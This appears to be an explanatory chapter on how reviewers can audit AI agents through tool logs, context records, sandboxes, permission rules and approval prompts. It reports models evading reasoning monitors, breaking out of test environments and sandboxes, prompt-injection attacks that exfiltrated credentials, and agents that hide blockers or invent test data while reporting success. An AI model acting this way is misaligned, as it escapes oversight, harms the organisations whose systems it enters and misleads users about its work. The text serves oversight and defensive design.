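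If the harness checks a skill's digital signature, it can confirm who published the skill and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest, and it covers only the skill's own files. If a signed skill fetches instructions from a web page, the page's owner can change what the agent reads at any time.

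## What humans can see and control

When an agent reads files through tool calls, the harness can record which file it opened, which lines came back and when, and a person can check that record. If a user instead puts a 500,000-token project in the prompt, the record shows only that the model received all of it. How much each passage affects the output depends on attention, which the model computes separately in each of its many layers. Providers don't normally return the attention values, and it would be hard to turn them into a statement such as "the model relied on line 270".

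A log of reads has a limit of its own. It shows what entered the context, but not what influenced the result.

### What a reviewer can learn from five lines

Suppose an agent has fixed the tax error from the earlier examples, and a reviewer has only this invented log:

```
14:02:11  rg -n "negative tax amount" src            8 lines returned
14:02:19  sed -n '210,329p' src/billing/invoice.py   120 lines returned
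14:02:30  sed -n '40,119p' src/shared/money.py       80 lines returned
14:03:05  edit src/shared/money.py                   1 replacement
14:03:12  pytest tests/billing/test_invoice.py       12 passed
```

The reviewer can tell that the agent had lines 40 to 119 of `money.py` in its context before it edited the file, and that the invoice tests passed afterward. The agent never opened `refund.py`, although the search may have returned a line or two from it. It didn't run the refund tests either, so the reviewer has good reason to ask it to.

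The log doesn't show whether the 120 lines of `invoice.py` contributed to the fix. The model may have needed them, or it may have recognized a common rounding mistake in `money.py` and would have made the same edit without them. Agents in ContextBench viewed needed code but left much of it off their final lists, so a read is weak evidence of use. A missing read is stronger evidence that the agent didn't use a file. If the text of `refund.py` never entered the context, the agent can't have relied on its current contents, though it might remember an older version from training if the project is public.

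The third line is odd because the agent went straight to line 40 of `money.py` without searching for `round_tax`. It could have guessed the location or learned it from an instruction file. The harness loads that file without a tool call, so it wouldn't appear in this log. A useful log has to include everything the harness adds to the context, including anything loaded without a tool call.

Reviewers can estimate whether a passage mattered only by running the agent repeatedly without it. If the agent fixes a bug in 18 of 20 runs when it can open `invoice.py`, and in 17 of 20 when the harness blocks that file, the file probably made little difference. If the agent fixes the bug in only 4 of the 20 blocked runs, the file made a large difference. But this comparison gives an average effect, and the run under review may have been an exception.

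The model's written reasoning may name the lines it used, but a reviewer can't depend on that. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, at least in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks a monitor could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape if it saw both the reasoning and the actions. The record of actions is harder to fake because the harness writes it, but only if the file is kept where the agent can't edit it, which rules out the project folder.

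### What a single transcript leaves out

A sub-agent often has its own transcript, so the main transcript contains only the question the sub-agent received and its short answer. To check the answer, a reviewer needs the sub-agent's transcript and a way to match it to the main one.

Compaction can also make it unclear why an agent broke an instruction. Suppose a user says at call 5 that the agent must not force the tax to zero, the harness compacts the history at call 40, and the agent forces the tax to zero at call 45. The full transcript on disk still includes the user's message, so the agent appears to have ignored it, but the summary may have dropped it. A reviewer can tell which happened only by seeing the exact context of call 45. Codex users can't see all of that context, because part of the compacted history is encrypted. A harness could record the context of every call without repeating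 the same text dozens of times by saving each piece once and listing the pieces that each call included.

Scripts also make an agent's work harder to see. A command such as `python count_conflicts.py` is one tool call whether the script opens one file or ten thousand, and the transcript contains only what the script prints. It helps that an operating system can record every file the script opens, but most of the text in those files never reached the model. A reviewer has to read the code to know whether the script handled that text correctly. The harness should keep a copy of the version that ran, because the agent may later overwrite or delete the script.

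Some of the evidence may be in another session. If yesterday's agent wrote in a memory file that `round_tax` caused the bug, today's transcript shows that the file was read, but not how the first agent reached its conclusion. A reviewer could trace the claim if the note identified the session it came from. Information can also pass between runs that nobody meant to connect. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had shared messages.

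Isolating an agent can also make it harder to watch. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Companies often monitor employees' computers with security software, but that software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says administrators can retrieve event logs afterward, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

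Even complete transcripts help only if somebody examines the right ones. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then used an agent to search about 141,000 of its own transcripts. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR.

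Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including logs from sub-agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 77 working years. At that scale, people have to trust one model's reading of another model's records, and the earlier search showed that an agent can overlook something important.

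### Keeping context as governed files

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything is Context*, propose a design that would close several of these gaps. Everything an agent can use appears as a file in one folder tree, including databases, outside tools and notes written by people. The system logs every operation on the tree and keeps different kinds of material apart:

- `/context/history/` is a permanent record of every input, output and intermediate step, with the time and the model version.
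- `/context/memory/` contains each agent's facts and summaries. Every entry refers to the part of the history it came from.
- `/context/pad/` contains temporary notes for one task, which the system can later archive, turn into memories or delete.

A program called the constructor chooses material that fits the token limit and the agent may see. It then writes a manifest, a list of what it included, what it left out and why. A second program, the updater, loads the selection into the context and replaces parts of it during the task, recording the time and source of each change.

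The third program, the evaluator, compares the model's answer with its sources. If the content passes, the evaluator saves it to memory with a confidence score and the source's identifier. If the confidence is low or the evaluator finds a contradiction, a person reviews the answer, and any correction goes into `/context/human/`.

In the compaction example, a record of this kind would let the reviewer see whether the user's message was in the context at call 45. It would also show what the system considered and rejected, which a list of tool calls doesn't. But it wouldn't show which of the included passages influenced the answer, and the stated reason for leaving something out may be only a low relevance score.

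Xu and colleagues built the design into an open-source framework called AIGNE and illustrated it with two short code examples: a chatbot that stores its conversations and facts about the user in a database, and an agent that uses GitHub's tools as if they were files. They report no measurements, so it is unknown whether reviewers with a manifest find mistakes faster, or how much the extra logging slows an agent down.

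The rule against deleting history also means that if an agent prints a password or a customer's medical record even once, a copy stays in the history. The history then needs at least as much protection as the original.

### Permissions, sandboxes and approval prompts

A developer can also restrict what an agent reads. A permission rule makes the harness refuse certain tool calls, such as any read of `.env`, a file that often contains passwords. But if the rule covers only the file-reading tool, a Python script can still open the file. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks programs can reach. It also restricts scripts, because something outside the agent's control, usually the operating system, enforces it. An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses an action.

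Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked users for approval before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic says they paid less attention the more prompts they saw. Most of the requests probably deserved approval, so the 93% alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic doesn't report how often users rejected harmful requests, which would be a better measure.

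Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude can read files but can write only inside the project folder, with no network access by default. This cut permission prompts by 84%. A later feature, auto mode, automatically checks actions before they run and catches about 83% of the ones where Claude goes further than it should.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. In effect, they watch the run and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic expects this supervision to get harder as agents write more complicated commands and users run several agents at once.

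The sandbox still lets Claude read files outside the project folder. This helps an agent that explores files to find what it needs, but it also exposes files unrelated to the task. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defenses are meant to detect actions the user didn't ask for, but these instructions came from the user. Blocking the network would have prevented the transfer, and a tighter file boundary would have kept Claude from reading the passwords.

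Claude Cowork has that tighter boundary. Its virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder, and passwords stay outside. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Read-only access stops the agent from damaging a file, but the agent can still disclose its contents. The system also has to check where links lead, because a link inside an allowed folder may point to a file outside it.

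An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a workspace file could lead Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork's network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic has since changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own credentials. It also points out that after this kind of injection attack, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. A reviewer would therefore have had little reason to suspect an attack.

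Approval can also come too late. Claude Code used to load a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could run commands. A developer who downloaded a stranger's repository just to review it could run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. After outsiders reported the problem, Anthropic changed Claude Code to wait for the user's answer before loading the settings.

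### Do agents stay inside a weak sandbox?

Sandboxes sometimes have unnoticed holes, and containment then depends on whether the agent uses them. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic built to measure this behavior. Claude receives a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, the test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the bait is a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The prompt may stress that the task is urgent, but it never tells Claude to leave the sandbox or gives it permission to. The whole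 test runs inside a second, secure sandbox, without the safeguards that Anthropic's products normally include.

Siren distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without a good justification. Mythos 5 used what was there without a good justification in 25.8% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The rate for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models was between 0.6% and 1.6%, but these newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases.

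The improvement also matters to ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with extra safeguards against misuse.

Anthropic added a few sentences to the system prompt that described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, and to about 2% or less for the newest models. Anthropic also tried auto mode and a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox. With all three measures together, unjustified use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models.

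Anthropic warns that these rates come from artificial situations and don't predict how often this happens in real work. The test could make the models look worse than they are because every scenario contains bait, or better if they behave well because they suspect a test. Anthropic doesn't fully know why the newer models improved, but thinks training on tasks with clear boundaries may have helped. Anthropic also says that none of this replaces fixing the sandbox.

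### Obstacles that agents don't report

Many users read only the agent's final message, so they won't learn about a problem that appears only in the log. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception", although an omission doesn't prove that the model meant to mislead anyone.

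Suppose a user asks an agent to test the tax fix on last year's refunds, which should be in `refunds_2025.csv`. The file is missing, so the agent invents three refunds, runs the program on them and reports that the fix works on refunds. That is true of the three invented refunds, but the user will assume that the agent tested the real data and may release the fix as a result.

OpenAI says added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Like the sandbox prompt, such instructions take developers little effort to add. They make an honest report more likely but don't guarantee one, and developers who use the same models in another harness may have to write their own.

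A harness could also check the agent's report against the log. Trying to open a missing file normally produces an error such as "No such file or directory", so the harness could add a list of failed reads to the agent's final message. But most runs include harmless failures, such as a wrong guess at a folder's name, and users would soon ignore a long list. It would be more useful to list only files that the user named and the agent never opened. That would catch the missing refunds file, but it would miss one that existed and was empty.
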